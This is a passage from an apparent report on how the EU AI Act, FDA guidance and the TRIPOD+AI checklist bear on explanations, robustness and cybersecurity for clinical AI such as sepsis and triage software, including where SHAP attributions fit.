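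The third row follows the law firm Taylor Wessing, which gives certain Class I devices as an example. The fourth row reflects the European Union's separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Some triage software is both a medical device and an Annex III system. The regulation requires this software to go through the medical device assessment but does not exempt it from the earlier start date, so its manufacturer should plan for December 2027.

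Article 13 will be the main requirement for explanations once the requirements apply. The provider must make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe features that help to explain the output. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers comply, but that is their own legal analysis. Article 13 does not require an attribution chart for each patient.

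Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take appropriate measures against threats such as poisoned training data, altered model components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The European Union has added a simpler way to comply for products that meet the cybersecurity rules of its Cyber Resilience Act, but that act excludes medical devices.

Article 86 gives patients the right to an explanation of a decision based on an Annex III system if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer, here the hospital, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Triage software may fall under this article, but being a medical device isn't enough to bring a sepsis alarm under it.

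It's unclear whether patients can use this right before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the amendment, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. European data protection law may already require an explanation when a computer makes a significant decision without human involvement.

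The requirements for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, which could narrow how Articles 13 and 15 apply to some devices. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a separate Commission proposal to move the medical device laws to Section B of Annex I, where Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly. Taylor Wessing notes that the same move was rejected in the 2026 amendment.

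### FDA requirements and guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its guidance is generally not binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its performance and its limitations for users, and discusses security threats such as data poisoning. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles, which include explaining a device's logic when that information is available. The FDA revises its guidance, so manufacturers should check for newer versions.

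Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also makes cybersecurity a legal duty for manufacturers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. These manufacturers must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, provide updates and list the software components. If a device calculates SHAP values with an open-source library, that library belongs on the list.

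Under another part of the same act, some decision-support software isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. For a model that uses patient records, a SHAP chart might help clinicians with that review.

### Reporting under TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for research papers on clinical prediction models. Neither the checklist nor Articles 13, 15 and 86 of the AI Act mention SHAP, and the FDA documents described above don't require it.

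Zhang and colleagues link SHAP to item 12e and to the items on fairness and interpretation. But they also say 12e covers discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, which are measures of performance. The item on interpretation concerns the study's results, not the reasons for a patient's prediction. Authors who report SHAP under these items are therefore adding something the checklist doesn't require.

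Other items are closer to what an auditor needs. Authors should describe how they built the model (12c), state whether their data and code are available (18e and 18f), and give enough detail about the full model for others to evaluate it (22). The items on performance in different groups and settings relate to robustness, but no item covers cybersecurity.

A paper could follow the whole checklist without identifying the background sample or how absent inputs were handled, and readers could not then reproduce its SHAP values. Authors who report attributions can supply these details by publishing the settings from their audit record as a supplement.
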